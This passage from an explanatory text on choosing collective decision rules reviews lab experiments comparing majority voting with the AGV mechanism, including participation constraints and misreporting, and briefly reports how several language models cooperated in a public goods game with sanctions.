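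Before people know their valuations, a majority vote is worth 0.50 to each on average, and having no project is worth 0. As the theory predicts, participants at this stage overwhelmingly preferred the vote or the AGV mechanism to the other two options. But someone who knows that her valuation is −1 expects to lose 0.25 from a vote, since the project will go ahead if both of the others want it. She and everyone else who dislikes the project do better with no project. This is the participation constraint that blocks efficient rules in theory, and participants behaved almost exactly as it predicts. In other versions, participants with valuations of −7 or −2 chose no project every time they could.

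If adopting majority voting required everyone's consent, a group of three would therefore adopt it only when all three liked the project, which happens one time in eight. This is an inference from what people chose, because Hoffmann and Renes did not give anyone a veto.

People with opposite interests can agree on a rule more easily when the status quo is a coin toss. Someone with a valuation of −1 expects to lose 0.50 from the toss and 0.25 from a vote, while someone with a valuation of 1 expects to gain 0.50 from the toss and 0.75 from a vote. People on both sides did tend to prefer the vote or the AGV mechanism to the toss, though in two of the four versions the pattern was not statistically clear for every valuation.

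The AGV mechanism did not perform as well as the theory says it should. Hoffmann and Renes used people's reports and votes to estimate the average gain per group, in euros:

| Possible valuations | AGV in theory | AGV in the lab | Majority vote in theory | Majority vote in the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
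| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| −3, −2, −1, 7 | 3.28 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 2.24 |

The biggest losses came from people who reported liking a project they disliked, or the reverse, even though honesty was a best response to how others behaved. Hoffmann and Renes describe an earlier test of the mechanism, by Attiyeh and colleagues in 2000, in which only about 10% of reports exactly matched people's true valuations. Incentive-compatible rules therefore don't guarantee honest reports, and a simpler rule can do better in practice. Participants seem to have noticed this, because their choices of rules followed the payoffs in the lab more closely than the theoretical payoffs.

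Hoffmann and Renes found no sign that people chose mechanisms for the sake of fairness. This contrasts with the results of Kosfeld and colleagues and with an experiment by Engelmann and Grüner, in which groups of five chose how many votes a project would need. A selfish person should choose one vote if they want the project and five if they oppose it, but people often chose two, three or four. Engelmann and Grüner used similar procedures to Hoffmann and Renes, so it is not clear why their results differ.

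### Language models in the same game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment for AI language models, with seven copies of a model playing 15 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all conventional models released in 2024, chose the sanctioning institution at least 97% of the time. They contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens and, unlike people, used rewards far more than punishments. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less cooperative on average. Of the 2024 models, o1-mini chose the sanctioning institution 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens, while o1-preview chose it 48% of the time and contributed 9.2.

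More reasoning did not always go with more free-riding, however. The average contribution of o3-mini, a model from January 2025, rose with each increase in its reasoning setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. At the medium setting, it always chose sanctions. At the highest setting, it still earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if no copy had contributed or punished, so punishment must have destroyed more tokens than contributions created. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the results may not apply to current systems.

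### Proposals and refusals that reveal information

None of these experiments tests the predictions that depend on what people infer from a proposal or a refusal. Hoffmann and Renes's participants had private information, but the experimenters supplied both options, and nobody learned whose choice the computer had used. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, players could refuse to join, but everyone had the same payoffs, so a refusal revealed nothing about a player's costs or valuations. The theories of informed principals, durable rules and ratifiable rules all require both private information and choices that can reveal it to other players.

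An experimenter could test durability by having pairs of people vote on whether to replace Holmstrom and Myerson's compromise rule with decision A. The theory predicts that type 2a will misreport his type after a failed vote. But some people lied under the AGV mechanism when it gained them nothing, so people in this experiment might not reason so carefully either. If type 2a kept reporting honestly, the vote would do less harm than the theory predicts.

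An experiment could test ratifiability using Cramton and Palfrey's cartel. Before choosing its output, each firm would report what it thought a rival's refusal to join meant. If firms did not take refusal as a sign of low costs, low-cost firms would gain nothing by refusing, and a cartel that fails in theory could succeed in the laboratory.
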